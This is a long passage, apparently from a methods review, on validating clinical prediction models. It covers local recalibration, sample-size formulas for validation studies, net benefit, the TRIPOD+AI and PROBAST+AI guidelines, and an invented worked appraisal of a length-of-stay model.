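| Visits or stays with sepsis | 5.9% | 7.1% | 3.7% | 2.2% |
| AUROC for the whole visit or stay | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC for sepsis in the next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |

The new version clearly outperformed the original, which had AUROCs of 0.65 to 0.84 in the same patients. The new version also kept most of its accuracy, with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.90, when Wong and colleagues counted only predictions made before doctors had ordered antibiotics, a lactate test or a culture. Because it had both a new algorithm and local tuning, they cannot say how much each contributed to the improvement.

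The differences between the four systems remain large even after tuning. Catching 60% of cases requires a cut-off score of 14 in Michigan and 37 at Emory, so using Emory's cut-off in Michigan would miss many more patients. The high AUROC at MetroHealth may partly reflect its case mix, since half of its patients left within about five hours, and a model can easily rank most of them below someone who is seriously ill.

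The figures for whole stays also overstate the model's performance, because any high score before sepsis begins counts as correct, however early. To find one case that begins within four hours of an alert, staff would have to evaluate 24 to 69 alerts. The study excluded the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site that began within the first hour, before a blood count was available.

### Does it help to train on several hospitals?

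Hospitals differ in how strongly each predictor affects the outcome, so a sample from one hospital measures only that hospital's version of the effect. Suppose the effect of living alone on the log-odds of a long stay varies between hospitals with a variance of τ². If developers train on K similar hospitals and then use the model in a new one, the error in this coefficient has a variance of roughly

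τ² + τ²/K + v

The first term is the new hospital's own departure from the average, the second comes from having sampled only K hospitals, and v is ordinary sampling error, which shrinks as the total number of patients grows. With τ² at 0.09 and v at 0.03 for 2,500 admissions, the results are:

| Training data | Error variance | Typical error in log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 admissions from one hospital | 0.210 | 0.46 |
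| 25,000 admissions from one hospital | 0.183 | 0.43 |
| 250 admissions from each of 10 hospitals | 0.129 | 0.36 |
| 2,500 admissions from each of 10 hospitals | 0.102 | 0.32 |

In this example, spreading 2,500 admissions over 10 hospitals helps more than collecting 10 times as many from one. But the typical error cannot fall below 0.30, the square root of τ², without data from the new hospital. The advantage of using several hospitals would be smaller if they differed less or if the original sample were so small that most of the error came from sampling.

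Experiments on real data also show that training on several databases helps, though less than developers might hope. In *The Impact of Multi-Institution Datasets* (2024), Rockenschaub and colleagues trained neural networks on four public intensive care databases from the United States and Europe. AUROC fell by up to 0.20 when a model trained on one database was tested on another. Training on several databases reduced the loss, but the combined models did only about as well on an unseen database as the best model trained on a single one. Combining databases is still useful because developers cannot know in advance which single database will suit a new hospital.

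The dementia study provides weaker support. John and colleagues chose a model trained on records from dozens of US healthcare organisations, partly because its results on other databases were more consistent. In internal validation, its AUROC was 0.81, compared with 0.83 for a model trained on German records. However, a model trained on US insurance claims did almost as well on other databases, and the training databases differ in many ways besides the number of organisations they cover.

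A dataset from many hospitals also lets developers see how performance varies between them, if they test the model in each hospital separately. The Beaulieu-Jones model had data from 973 hospitals, but its random test sample mixed them together. Riley and colleagues recommend setting aside at least 20 whole hospitals or practices for testing, chosen in advance to cover a wide range of patients and settings. They calculated the AUROC of QRISK2 separately in 364 British general practices. The average was 0.83, and the 95% prediction interval for a new practice was 0.76 to 0.88.

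### What recalibration and retraining can repair

A hospital can use data from its own patients to adapt an existing model. The simplest change is to re-estimate the intercept, which raises or lowers every patient's predicted risk until the average matches the observed rate. With more data, the hospital can also re-estimate the calibration slope, which corrects predictions that are too extreme or too close together. With still more, it can re-estimate individual coefficients, add predictors or build a new model.

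The example of the hospital with slow discharges shows what each step does:

| Patients in the second hospital | Original prediction | New intercept | New intercept and slope | New coefficient for living alone | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 over 80 and living alone | 25% | 32% | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 200 with complex illnesses | 25% | 32% | 38% | 25% | 25% |
| 600 others | 10% | 14% | 10% | 10% | 10% |

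A new intercept corrects the predicted total of long stays, which may be enough for planning beds, but it makes the predictions worse for 800 of the 1,000 patients. A new intercept and slope put the calibration curve exactly on the diagonal, because 38% of the 400 patients in the two higher-risk groups do stay long. The model still doesn't separate patients who are waiting for home care from patients who are ill. Only the new coefficient separates them and changes how patients are ranked, which raises the AUROC from 0.70 to 0.73.

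Simple adjustments often improve a model's calibration considerably. Riley and colleagues describe a model of death from breast cancer, tested in eight countries. The 95% prediction interval for its calibration slope ran from 0.41 to 1.58. After researchers re-estimated only the baseline death rate in each country, the interval narrowed to between 0.93 and 1.08.

Gulati and colleagues updated their cardiovascular models in three ways. A new intercept reduced the average calibration error by a median of 56%, and a new intercept and slope reduced it by 93%. Re-estimating every coefficient barely improved calibration further.

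They also looked for harm, meaning a net benefit below that of treating everyone or treating no one. They checked every treatment threshold from half to twice the average risk. Before updating, 91% of the models were harmful at one or more of these thresholds. This fell to 73% with a new intercept, 53% with a new intercept and slope, and 48% with all coefficients re-estimated. These rates are high partly because harm at a single threshold was enough for a model to count as harmful. At a threshold equal to the average risk, only 8% of the original models were harmful, and none were with a new intercept. The gains from updating are also somewhat overstated, because the researchers updated and tested each model on the same trial data.

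A small hospital that retrains a model by re-estimating its 30 coefficients faces the same sample size problem as the original developers, so it may correct errors caused by moving the model between hospitals but introduce overfitting. Updating the coefficients also cannot compensate for a diagnosis that the hospital rarely records or a predictor that becomes available only after doctors have acted. To see whether retraining is worth the effort, Rockenschaub and colleagues suggest also training a model on the new hospital's data alone. If this local model does no better than the imported one, outcomes for the hospital's patients are probably just harder to predict.

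### What does a validation prove?

Many methodologists regard external validation as the necessary test. Riley and colleagues argue that researchers should not run a trial of a model's effect on patients until at least one external validation has shown that the model's predictions are reliable. Rockenschaub and colleagues want such validation to become the standard in most cases, because without it a hospital may not notice that a model has stopped working. For example, an independent test of the first Epic model before its release could have exposed the problem before hundreds of hospitals were using it.

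In *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (2023), Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues argue that a good validation result describes only one setting in one period, because patients and measurements differ between places and change over time. In *The myth of generalisability in clinical research and machine learning in health care* (2020), Futoma and colleagues question whether a model needs to work everywhere. A model that works well in one hospital can be valuable there even if it fails in another. Some researchers go further and want to replace external validation with repeated testing on each hospital's own data.

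Local testing matters more when a model's performance varies widely between hospitals. Riley and colleagues describe a model for diagnosing blood clots in the leg that was tested in 12 studies with 10,014 patients. On average it predicted 2% more clots than occurred, but the 95% prediction interval for a new population ran from 0.38 to 2.72 clots predicted for each one that occurred. A hospital could not tell from those studies whether the model would predict well under half the true number or more than twice as many. The recalibrated breast cancer model has a narrow interval, so results from other countries are a much better guide to how it will perform locally.

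Local testing has limits too. A general practice with 10,000 patients would have only about 50 people with the disease the case-finding model is meant to detect. That is too few to measure the model's accuracy precisely, and some of them would have no diagnosis in the records. Once staff act on a model's predictions, their actions change the outcomes used to test it. A hospital can avoid this by first running the model with its scores hidden from clinicians.

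Rockenschaub and colleagues accept part of both arguments. They think a single external validation cannot show that a model works in general, and that researchers should choose test hospitals to match their claim. A model meant for Germany should be tested in a range of German hospitals, and if it works there, its failure in a poorer country would not change that result. Wong and colleagues still advise every hospital that adopts the second Epic model to test it locally. Results from their four sites give a fifth hospital a reasonable idea of the AUROC to expect, but the cut-offs ranged from 14 to 37, so the hospital would need data from its own patients to decide when the alert should sound.

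## How large must a validation study be, and what must it measure?

A validation study needs enough patients to measure a model's performance precisely, and it needs to measure calibration and usefulness as well as discrimination. Many published studies have fallen short on both counts.

### The rule of 100 events

The older advice, from a 2005 study by Vergouwe and colleagues, was to test a model on at least 100 patients with the outcome and 100 without it. They asked how many patients researchers need to detect a given fall in performance.

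In *Sample size considerations for the external validation of a multivariable prognostic model*, Collins, Ogundimu and Altman (2015) examined how close an estimate of a model's performance is likely to be to the true value. They used the records of more than 2 million patients from 364 British general practices to test six models of cardiovascular disease or type 2 diabetes. They treated each model's performance in the full dataset as its true performance, then measured its performance in 10,000 random samples at each of 12 sizes, from 5 to 1,000 events.

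In validation samples with 100 events, more than 80% of the estimates of QRISK2's c-statistic in women were within 5% of the true value of 0.79 (about 0.75 to 0.83). Estimating the calibration slope with the same precision required many more events. In the full dataset, QRISK2 overestimated risk in high-risk women, and samples with as many as 1,000 events did not show the full extent of this error. Collins and colleagues recommended at least 100 events and preferably 200 or more.

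Very small validation studies can produce absurd results. Collins and colleagues cite a study that tested a score for predicting death after chest surgery in 155 patients, eight of whom died. The score had an AUROC of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.91 to 0.99). Another study had a single event and reported an AUROC of 1.00 (confidence interval 1.00 to 1.00). With one event, an AUROC of 1.00 means only that the model gave the patient who had the event a higher risk than every other patient.

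*External validation of multivariable prediction models* (Collins, de Groot and colleagues, 2014) reviewed 78 validation studies published in leading medical journals in 2010. The datasets had a median of 106 events, and 48% had fewer than 100. Of the studies, 68% did not assess calibration, and only one assessed clinical usefulness.

Later reviews suggest that these problems persist. Wessler and colleagues found that tests of cardiovascular models often had few events, and Zepeda-Lugo and colleagues found that most intensive care studies omitted calibration. *powerROC* (2025), which describes a web tool for planning validation studies, calls the sample size calculation "often overlooked".

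Researchers still publish small validation studies, though some now acknowledge their limits. *Development and external validation of a risk prediction model* tests a model for predicting early failure of intravenous catheters on 145 patients, with 48 events. The researchers call the test an initial assessment and advise caution about its calibration and decision curve results.

Snell and colleagues (2021) found in simulations that a validation study with 100 events and 100 non-events may not give precise results, particularly for calibration. Precision also depends on how widely the model's predicted risks are spread, so a fixed number of events won't give the same precision for every model.

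### Precision of the observed-to-expected ratio

*Minimum sample size for external validation of a clinical prediction model* (Riley, Debray and colleagues, 2021) replaced the fixed rule with four calculations, one each for the O/E ratio, the calibration slope, the AUROC and net benefit. Researchers decide how wide a confidence interval they can accept for each measure, calculate how many patients that requires, and use the largest of the four numbers.

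The calculation for the O/E ratio is the simplest:

SE = √[(1 − φ) / O]

n = (1 − φ) / (φ × SE²)

O is the number of observed events, φ is the proportion of patients who have the outcome, and n is the number of patients. SE is the standard error of ln(O/E), which measures how much ln(O/E) would vary between samples. The second formula follows from the first because O = n × φ.

The 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate on the log scale. If the O/E ratio is 1 and the standard error is 0.051, the interval runs from about 0.905 to 1.105. When half of patients have the outcome, this target requires 385 patients, the figure that Riley and colleagues give. For the running examples, the formula gives:

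- **Long-stay model:** 0.8 / (0.2 × 0.051²) = 1,538 admissions, with about 308 long stays.
- **Case-finding model:** 0.995 / (0.005 × 0.051²) = 76,510 records, with about 383 cases.

The second target may be stricter than necessary, because distinguishing a prevalence of 0.50% from one of 0.45% or 0.55% might not change any decision. For a model of heart valve failure, which affected 1.8% of patients, Riley and colleagues accepted a standard error of 0.245, giving an interval from 0.62 to 1.62. The same target would reduce the case-finding study to 3,316 records, but these would contain only about 17 cases, and the true number of cases could still be 60% higher than the model predicted. A clinic that uses the prediction to plan follow-up tests would probably want a narrower interval.

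### Precision of the calibration slope and AUROC

The formula for the calibration slope uses each patient's predicted risk, p, and its log-odds, L. If the model is well calibrated, the number of patients is

n = S₀ / [SE² × (S₀S₂ − S₁²)]

where SE is now the standard error of the slope. S₀ is the average of p(1 − p) across patients, S₁ is the average of L × p(1 − p), and S₂ is the average of L² × p(1 − p).

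Estimating the slope takes fewer patients when the predicted risks are more widely spread, just as a line's gradient is easier to measure from points that are far apart. Riley and colleagues calculated the sample size for a model of blood clots in the leg, for which S₀ was 0.1289, S₁ was −0.1237 and S₂ was 0.2784. Estimating the slope with a standard error of 0.051 required 2,407 patients, about 529 of them with a clot.

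For the AUROC, written C below, the standard error is

SE² = C(1 − C)(1 + mA) / [n²φ(1 − φ)]

where m is n/2 − 1, and A is the sum of (1 − C)/(2 − C) and C/(1 + C).

Because m also depends on n, a computer tries different values of n until the standard error reaches the target. If the expected AUROC is 0.7 and 10% of patients have the outcome, the study needs 1,154 patients to get a confidence interval from about 0.65 to 0.75.

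### Net benefit at one threshold

Suppose a hospital assigns a discharge planner to every patient whose predicted risk of a long stay is at least 30%. By choosing this threshold, it accepts up to seven unnecessary assignments for every three that are needed. One unnecessary assignment therefore does 3/7 as much harm as a needed one does good. Net benefit uses this ratio as its weight:

net benefit = TP/n − (FP/n) × t/(1 − t)

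TP is the number of true positives, FP is the number of false positives, and t is the threshold.

The first section's example had 1,000 admissions, 130 long stays and a model that doubled everyone's risk. At a threshold of 30%, the model flags 300 patients, 80 of whom have long stays. Its net benefit is 0.080 − 0.220 × 0.3/0.7, or −0.014. The alternatives compare as follows:

| Who gets a planner | Flagged | True positives | False positives | Net benefit |
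|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Everyone | 1,000 | 130 | 870 | −0.243 |
| Patients flagged by the doubled risks | 300 | 80 | 220 | −0.014 |
| Patients flagged by the correct risks | 100 | 40 | 60 | 0.014 |

Doubling the predicted risks leaves the AUROC at 0.73 but makes using the model worse than having no model. With the correct risks, using the model is worth as much as finding 14 long-stay patients per 1,000 admissions with no false alarms.

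A decision curve plots a model's net benefit across a range of thresholds and compares it with treating everyone and treating no one. Clinicians and patients should set the range, because it reflects how they weigh the harm of missing a case against the harm of treating someone unnecessarily. Van Calster and colleagues object to choosing the threshold that maximises sensitivity plus specificity, because this gives equal weight to the error rates in patients with and without the outcome.

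ADNEX, a model that estimates the risk that an ovarian tumour is malignant, illustrates the method. It was tested in 894 women scheduled for surgery. Clinicians' thresholds for advanced surgery ranged from 5% to 40%, and across that range the model had a higher net benefit than giving advanced surgery to every woman or to none. At a threshold of 10%, there were 414 true positives and 164 false positives, which gives a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman advanced surgery. The gain is small, even with an AUROC of 0.91, because nearly half the tumours were malignant and missing one is much worse than operating unnecessarily.

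Net benefit cannot exceed φ, so researchers often divide it by φ to get the standardised net benefit, which has a maximum of 1. Its sample size formula is

n = [sens(1 − sens)/φ + w² × spec(1 − spec)/(1 − φ) + w²(1 − spec)²/(φ(1 − φ))] / SE²

where SE is the standard error of the standardised net benefit. Sens is the sensitivity and spec the specificity at threshold t, and w is (1 − φ)/φ × t/(1 − t).

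### How many patients the running examples need

The table shows the results of all four formulas, assuming that both models are well calibrated and their log-odds are distributed in a roughly bell-shaped curve. The assumed AUROCs are about 0.75 for the long-stay model and 0.83 for the case-finding model, and the net benefit thresholds are 30% and 2%, respectively.

| Measure | Width of 95% interval | Long-stay admissions (events) | Case-finding records (events) |
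|---|---|---|---|
| O/E ratio | 0.2 | 1,538 (308) | 76,510 (383) |
| Calibration slope | 0.3 | about 1,650 (330) | about 20,100 (100) |
| AUROC | 0.1 | about 570 (114) | about 13,100 (65) |
| Standardised net benefit | 0.2 | about 820 (163) | about 20,300 (102) |

The long-stay study therefore needs about 1,650 admissions, while the rule of 100 events would have required 500. The case-finding study needs 76,510 records unless the researchers accept a less precise O/E ratio.

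The width of 0.3 for the slope comes from Riley, Snell and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 3)*. A width of 0.2 would require about 3,700 admissions or 45,200 records. They tested whether this extra precision is worthwhile, using the ISARIC 4C model of deterioration in covid-19. They simulated 100 validation studies at each size, assuming that the model was perfectly calibrated:

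| Patients | Events | Typical spread of the observed risk at a given predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| 233 | 100 | 20 to 25 percentage points |
| 466 | 200 | 15 to 20 percentage points |
| 949 | 408 | 5 to 15 percentage points |
| 2,137 | 918 | 5 to 10 percentage points |

Estimating the calibration slope with an interval 0.3 wide required 949 patients, and narrowing the interval to 0.2 required 2,137. Riley and colleagues considered 949 sensible because, in their simulation, the larger sample made the calibration curves only a little steadier. They advise other researchers to run the same simulation and check that the curves are steady near the thresholds used to decide treatment.

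The required sample size depends heavily on the assumed distribution of predicted risks. For the heart valve model, Riley and colleagues calculated that estimating the calibration slope required 9,835 patients, using a skewed distribution that matched the published one. A bell-shaped distribution judged by eye gave 4,555, and one derived from the AUROC alone gave 17,049. If researchers know little about the distribution to expect, they can estimate it from a pilot study and count the pilot patients towards the final sample.

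Missing data increase the required sample size further. If 5% of patients will lack an outcome or a predictor, a study that needs 949 complete records should recruit 999.

Researchers using electronic records often have a fixed dataset, so they can calculate how precise its estimates will be. A general practice of 10,000 patients would have about 50 cases, so the confidence interval for the case-finding model's O/E ratio would run from about 0.76 to 1.32, even if the model were perfectly calibrated.

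A model that predicts length of stay in days, rather than whether a stay will be long, needs a different sample size calculation, covering R², the average error, the calibration slope and the variance of the errors. Riley and colleagues worked through this calculation for a model of back pain scores that had an R² of 0.40 in 53 patients. Estimating R² to within 0.05 required 886 patients, while the other three measures required between 184 and 258.

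### What a sound validation reports

Researchers should apply the finished model, with its coefficients and intercept unchanged, to every eligible patient in the period studied. If they refit the coefficients first, they are testing a new model. They can also report a recalibrated version, but separately from the original.

Calibration cannot be checked for some published models because they do not provide a predicted risk. Of the 120 models in the review by Collins and colleagues, 62 were points scores, and only nine of these came with a way to convert the total into a predicted risk. In 64% of the 78 studies in the review, researchers appeared to have excluded patients with missing data.

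A validation study also needs to report how its patients differ from those used to develop the model. Of the 45 articles that only tested existing models, nine compared the two groups, and 17 deliberately used a different definition of the outcome. The developers' involvement in testing may also affect the results. The average c-statistic was 0.78 with their involvement and 0.72 without it, although the two sets of studies tested different models.

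The results should include the number of patients and events, a smooth calibration curve with its confidence interval, the O/E ratio and calibration slope, and the AUROC with its interval. Researchers often relied instead on the Hosmer-Lemeshow test, which compares observed and predicted events in groups of patients. A badly calibrated model can pass this test in a small sample, while in a large sample a trivial error can make a well calibrated model fail.

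### Accuracy, F1 and the precision-recall curve

Van Calster and colleagues assessed 32 performance measures for yes-or-no outcomes. They recommend the AUROC, a smooth calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of predicted risks for patients with and without the outcome. They advise against 15 measures, including accuracy and F1, which are common in machine learning.

Van Calster and colleagues require, among other things, that a measure be "proper", meaning that wrong risks cannot be expected to score better than the correct ones. Accuracy, the share of patients classified correctly, fails this requirement at most thresholds. In the test of ADNEX, 23% more tumours were malignant than the model predicted. Recalibration raised the predicted risks, which meant more unnecessary advanced surgery but fewer missed cancers at the 10% threshold, and both accuracy and F1 became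 markedly worse. Accuracy counts the two errors equally, although a 10% threshold implies that a missed cancer is nine times as bad as an unnecessary operation.

Accuracy also favours flagging nobody when an outcome is rare, as with the stays of more than 30 days discussed earlier. Among 100,000 people, the case-finding search from the first section flagged 400 with the disease and 9,950 without it. Its accuracy is about 90%, compared with 99.5% for flagging nobody.

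F1 combines precision, the share of flagged patients who have the disease, with recall, another name for sensitivity:

F1 = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

FN, the number of missed cases, is 100 here, so F1 is 0.07. The formula leaves out the 89,550 people whom the search correctly cleared. If the researchers instead treated being healthy as the outcome, F1 would be 0.95 for the same classifications.

A precision-recall curve plots precision against recall at every threshold. Researchers who prefer it to the AUROC for rare diseases argue that it exposes false alarms. Van Calster and colleagues reply that it ignores people correctly classified as disease-free, and that the area under it depends on how common the disease is. A random ranking would have an area of about 0.005 when 1 person in 200 has the disease and 0.5 when half do, so areas cannot be compared between populations where the disease is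 not equally common.

The concern about false alarms is still justified. Reporting precision and sensitivity at the intended threshold shows false alarms directly, and Van Calster and colleagues accept both as additions to their recommended measures. They limit their objection to decisions about patients, because some imaging tasks, such as marking lesions on a scan, have no clear count of correctly cleared cases.

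Experts disagree about how to treat uncertainty in net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues advise reporting confidence intervals for other performance measures but not for measures of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit, citing a continuing debate. Riley and colleagues base one of their four sample size calculations on the confidence interval for net benefit, and want it at least to exclude zero, the net benefit of treating no one. A study that follows Riley and colleagues can satisfy both groups, because a hospital need not base its decision on the reported interval.

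### When a pooled result hides differences between hospitals

A large validation can give a precise average that describes few of the hospitals in it. Suppose researchers test the long-stay model in 20 hospitals, with 1,538 admissions from each. The average O/E ratio is 1, but the hospitals' true ratios vary, with a standard deviation (τ) of 0.15 on the log scale. There are three ways to report the result:

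| Analysis | 95% interval for O/E |
|---|---|
| Treat all 30,760 admissions as one hospital | 0.98 to 1.02 |
| Confidence interval for the average hospital | 0.93 to 1.07 |
| Prediction interval for a new hospital | 0.72 to 1.38 |

The prediction interval adds the variation between hospitals to the uncertainty in the average. On the log scale, it is

average ± k × √(τ² + SE²)

where SE is the standard error of the average, and k is 2.10 for 20 hospitals. Because τ describes real differences, a million more admissions from the same hospitals would hardly narrow the interval. A manager at another hospital should therefore expect anything from 28% fewer long stays than predicted to 38% more.

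QRISK2 shows the same contrast in real data. The confidence interval for its average AUROC was 0.826 to 0.833, far narrower than the prediction interval for a new practice given in the previous section. Riley and colleagues note that two earlier evaluations of QRISK2 reported results only for all practices combined.

With hundreds of sites, researchers can plot each site's AUROC against its number of events. AUROCs from small practices vary widely by chance, so the plot includes limits that should contain 95% of practices. About 18 of 364 practices would fall outside these limits by chance, but a practice far below them deserves investigation. Riley and colleagues found that QRISK2's AUROC was lower in practices with older patients and more smokers, possibly because patients there were more alike in risk.

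### Enough events in each patient group

An overall result can also hide errors in groups of patients. In a test on British general practice records, the Framingham score predicted only 3% more cardiovascular disease among women than occurred. When Riley and colleagues looked at five-year age groups, they found that the score overestimated risk at ages 40 to 64 and underestimated it at ages 70 to 74, and these errors had largely cancelled out. QRISK2 had almost the same overall result but was accurate at all ages.

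The precision of an estimate for one group depends on the number of events in that group. If 5% of admissions come from nursing homes, a long-stay study with 1,650 admissions has about 83 of these patients and 17 long stays among them. Even with perfect calibration in this group, the confidence interval for the O/E ratio would run from about 0.65 to 1.54. Narrowing it to between 0.905 and 1.105 would require 1,538 nursing home patients, or 30,760 admissions in total. Researchers could reach 1,538 sooner by including extra nursing home patients, as long as they report the group separately or reweight the overall results.

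A small study that finds no difference between groups is weak evidence that the model works equally well in all of them. Checking many groups increases the risk of finding a problem that isn't real. If researchers test a well calibrated model in 10 separate groups, there is about a 40% chance that at least one 95% interval will exclude the correct value. They should choose the groups in advance and report the number of events and the interval for each.

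## What must a published model report, and how is its risk of bias judged?

Readers can check a model's sample size, calibration and results in different patient groups only if the researchers publish them. A reporting guideline lists what researchers should disclose, and an appraisal tool helps readers decide whether to believe the results.

A study can report its methods clearly and still use bad ones. If the developers of the long-stay model drop every admission with a missing value and state this in the report, they have followed the reporting guideline on missing data. A reviewer using an appraisal tool would still rate the study at higher risk of bias, because admissions with complete records are not typical of all admissions.

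### From TRIPOD to TRIPOD+AI

The main reporting guideline for prediction models is TRIPOD (Transparent Reporting of a multivariable prediction model for Individual Prognosis Or Diagnosis). The original 2015 checklist had 22 items and mainly addressed regression models, which researchers can publish as an equation. Many machine learning models have no simple equation, and sometimes readers cannot tell which predictors a model uses.

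Collins, Moons and colleagues (2024), in *TRIPOD+AI statement*, replaced the earlier checklist with one that covers both regression and machine learning and has 27 items, divided into 52 parts. They chose the items through two survey rounds, the second with 200 respondents, and a consensus meeting that included patient representatives. The table shows the items that matter most for models built from health records, with examples for the long-stay model.

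| Subject (item) | What researchers should report | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Data source (5, 6) | Where the data came from and why, how well they represent the target population, the dates, and the number and location of hospitals | Adult emergency admissions to two city hospitals, 2022 to 2024 |
| Sample size (10, 21) | How they arrived at the size and why it was sufficient, separately for development and evaluation, with the number of events in each analysis | 30 candidate parameters, so at least 2,694 admissions for development |
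| Missing data (11, 20) | How much was missing, how they handled it and why they left anyone out | 40% of admissions lacked a predictor value; multiple imputation |
| Performance, including calibration (12, 23) | Every measure and plot, with confidence intervals, including results for key groups | Calibration curve, slope and O/E ratio, overall and for nursing home patients |
| Fairness (14 and others) | Any methods used to address unfairness, and the reasons for them | Separate calibration checks by ethnic group; no correction applied |
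| Model availability (22) | Enough detail to make predictions for new patients, and any restrictions on use | The intercept and every coefficient, free to use |
| Analysis code (18) | Whether others can obtain the code used to clean the data and to build and test the model | Code in a public repository |

Item 22 covers the formula or working software that a hospital needs to test the model on its own patients, while item 18 covers the analysis code that a researcher needs to check whether future information entered the predictors. Item 22 also allows access through a software interface, so a company could comply without revealing its formula.

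Fairness appears in a dozen parts of the checklist because unfairness can enter at many stages. For example, researchers should report whether they assessed the outcome in the same way across social groups. If one group sees doctors less often and so has more undiagnosed cases, the case-finding model would learn to underestimate that group's risk. Collins and colleagues warn that including enough people from each group does not guarantee fairness.

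Researchers must also describe how users should handle missing or poor-quality inputs when using the model. If they artificially balanced the numbers of patients with and without the outcome, they should report how they then recalibrated the predictions.

Collins and colleagues think many of the checklist's principles apply to large language models, although they did not consider these models when they wrote it. TRIPOD-LLM, a separate extension published in 2025, covers studies that use these models in health care. TRIPOD-Cluster, published in 2023, covers data from several hospitals or databases.

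### The four domains of PROBAST

PROBAST, the Prediction model Risk Of Bias ASsessment Tool, dates from 2019. Reviewers answer 20 questions about a study, grouped into four domains:

- **Participants.** Did the researchers use a suitable data source and include the right patients? Leaving out patients who died within seven days, as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues did, would count against a study here.
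- **Predictors.** Did they measure predictors in the same way for everyone, without knowing the outcome, and would the values be available when the model runs? Models that use discharge codes to predict death in hospital fail the last test.
- **Outcome.** Did they define and measure the outcome in the same way for everyone, without using the predictors to decide who had it?
- **Analysis.** Did they have enough events, handle missing data properly, allow for overfitting, and measure both calibration and discrimination?

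Reviewers can answer each question "yes", "probably yes", "probably no", "no" or "no information", and "yes" is always the favourable answer. They use the answers to rate each domain's risk of bias as low, high or unclear.

A study is at low risk of bias only if all four domains are, and one high-risk domain makes the whole study high risk. Hunik rated the Sjögren's syndrome model by Dros and colleagues as low risk for participants and predictors, unclear for the outcome and high for analysis, so its overall rating was high. The rule is this strict because good work in one domain cannot cancel an error in another. If test patients have leaked into the training data, the AUROC will be too high however carefully the researchers chose their patients.

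Reviewers can also downgrade a model rated low risk in all four domains if nobody has validated it externally. *A systematic review of clinical health conditions predicted by machine learning* applied this rule to models built from primary care data, but exempted those with an exceptionally large sample and some internal validation.

Applicability, which is judged separately from risk of bias, is whether a study fits the reader's purpose. Retel Helmrich, Mikolić and colleagues (2022), in *Does poor methodological quality of prediction modeling studies translate to poor model performance?*, assessed models for predicting recovery from brain injury. One of them, APACHE II, scores how ill intensive care patients are. It was rated at high risk of bias solely because of its analysis. It also raised high concern about applicability because its developers had studied intensive care patients in general.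 That concern would not apply to a reader interested in general intensive care.

### What PROBAST+AI changed

The 2019 tool used "risk of bias" for flaws both in how researchers built a model and in how they measured its accuracy. *PROBAST+AI* (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025) separates the two. Reviewers answer 16 questions about the quality of development and 18 about the risk of bias in evaluation. Eleven questions, on participants, predictors and outcome, are the same in both parts.

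Moons and colleagues compare a model to a drug or a medical device, which a company develops once but others can test many times. Bias means a systematic gap between reported and true performance, so the term applies only when someone has measured performance. How well a model was built does not determine whether a test of it is trustworthy. For example, a trustworthy test can show that a badly built model predicts poorly.

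The analysis questions now cover mistakes common in machine learning. Reviewers ask whether information from the training data leaked into the test data, whether researchers repeated every modelling step when they used bootstrapping or cross-validation, and whether they tested the model on data with the real proportion of events. Reviewers no longer ask whether researchers chose predictors by testing each one separately against the outcome.

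Moons and colleagues distinguish bias, which makes results systematically too high or too low, from imprecision, which gives a small validation a wide confidence interval. They still kept sample size among the questions on bias in evaluation. A reviewer could therefore mark down a small but otherwise sound validation for imprecision, even if its result is unbiased.

### A worked appraisal of a length-of-stay model

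The following study is invented, but its errors are realistic. A hospital team takes 2,000 adult emergency admissions, including 400 long stays (more than seven days). The team considers 30 candidate parameters, all recorded by the time of admission, and drops 800 admissions that lack a value for at least one of them. The remaining 1,200 admissions include 240 long stays.

To balance the data, the team copies each long stay until it appears four times, which gives 960 long stays and 960 short ones. It then splits the 1,920 records at random, using 70% to train a gradient boosting model and 30% to test it. The AUROC in the test records is 0.92, and the team does not report calibration.

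The first three domains raise little concern. The team included all adult emergency admissions, the predictors would be available in practice, and the length of stay comes from recorded times. Doctors knew many of the predictors when they decided whom to discharge, but this cannot distort how the hospital counts the days. A reviewer could therefore answer "probably yes" when asked whether the outcome was measured independently of the predictors.

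The analysis fails for several reasons:

- **Sample size.** The team had 1,200 admissions, fewer than half of the 2,694 that even a logistic regression with 30 parameters would need.
- **Missing data.** The team dropped 40% of admissions instead of imputing the missing values.
- **Balancing.** The team never rescaled the predictions after balancing the data, so the risks are far too high.
- **Leakage.** The team copied records before splitting them, so about 97% of the long-stay records in the test set have at least one copy in the training set. The model can recognise these patients instead of predicting their stays.
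- **Performance measures.** Without a calibration curve, readers cannot see that the risks are too high.

A second hospital then tests the unchanged model on 3,000 consecutive emergency admissions, including 600 long stays, and imputes the missing values. The AUROC is 0.68. The model predicts 1,350 long stays, so the O/E ratio is 0.44.

| Domain | Concern about the quality of development | Risk of bias in the first hospital's result | Risk of bias in the second hospital's result |
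|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Low | Low | Low |
| Predictors | Low | Low | Low |
| Outcome | Low | Low | Low |
| Analysis | High | High | Low |
| Overall | High | High | Low |

The low risk-of-bias rating in the last column means that readers can believe the AUROC of 0.68, not that the model is good. If the predictors had included the number of blood tests during the whole stay, the second hospital's test would also have failed, in the predictors domain. If a third hospital wanted to use the model for planned surgery, concern about applicability would be high even though the second hospital's test was sound.

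### How well do studies comply?

Compliance is poor. The most detailed figures come from two reviews of the same 152 machine learning studies, which were published in 2018 and 2019 and drawn from a random sample of search results across all medical fields.

The first, *Completeness of reporting of clinical prediction models developed using supervised machine learning* (Andaur Navarro, Damen and colleagues, 2022), used the 2015 checklist. The median study met 38.7% of the applicable items, and the best met 65%. Only five of the 152 studies reported following TRIPOD.

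| What the study reported | Share of studies |
|---|---|
| Source of the data | 98% |
| Method of internal validation | 91% |
| A measure of discrimination | 70% |
| How missing data were handled | 29% |
| Justification of the sample size | 18% |
| A measure of calibration | 12.5% |
| The full model (116 studies to which this applied) | 5% |

The overall figure comes from strict scoring, in which a study received credit for an item only if it reported every part. For example, 91% of studies described their internal validation, but only 14.5% reported every part of the item on model building. Giving partial credit, however, would not help a hospital test a model that its developers never published.

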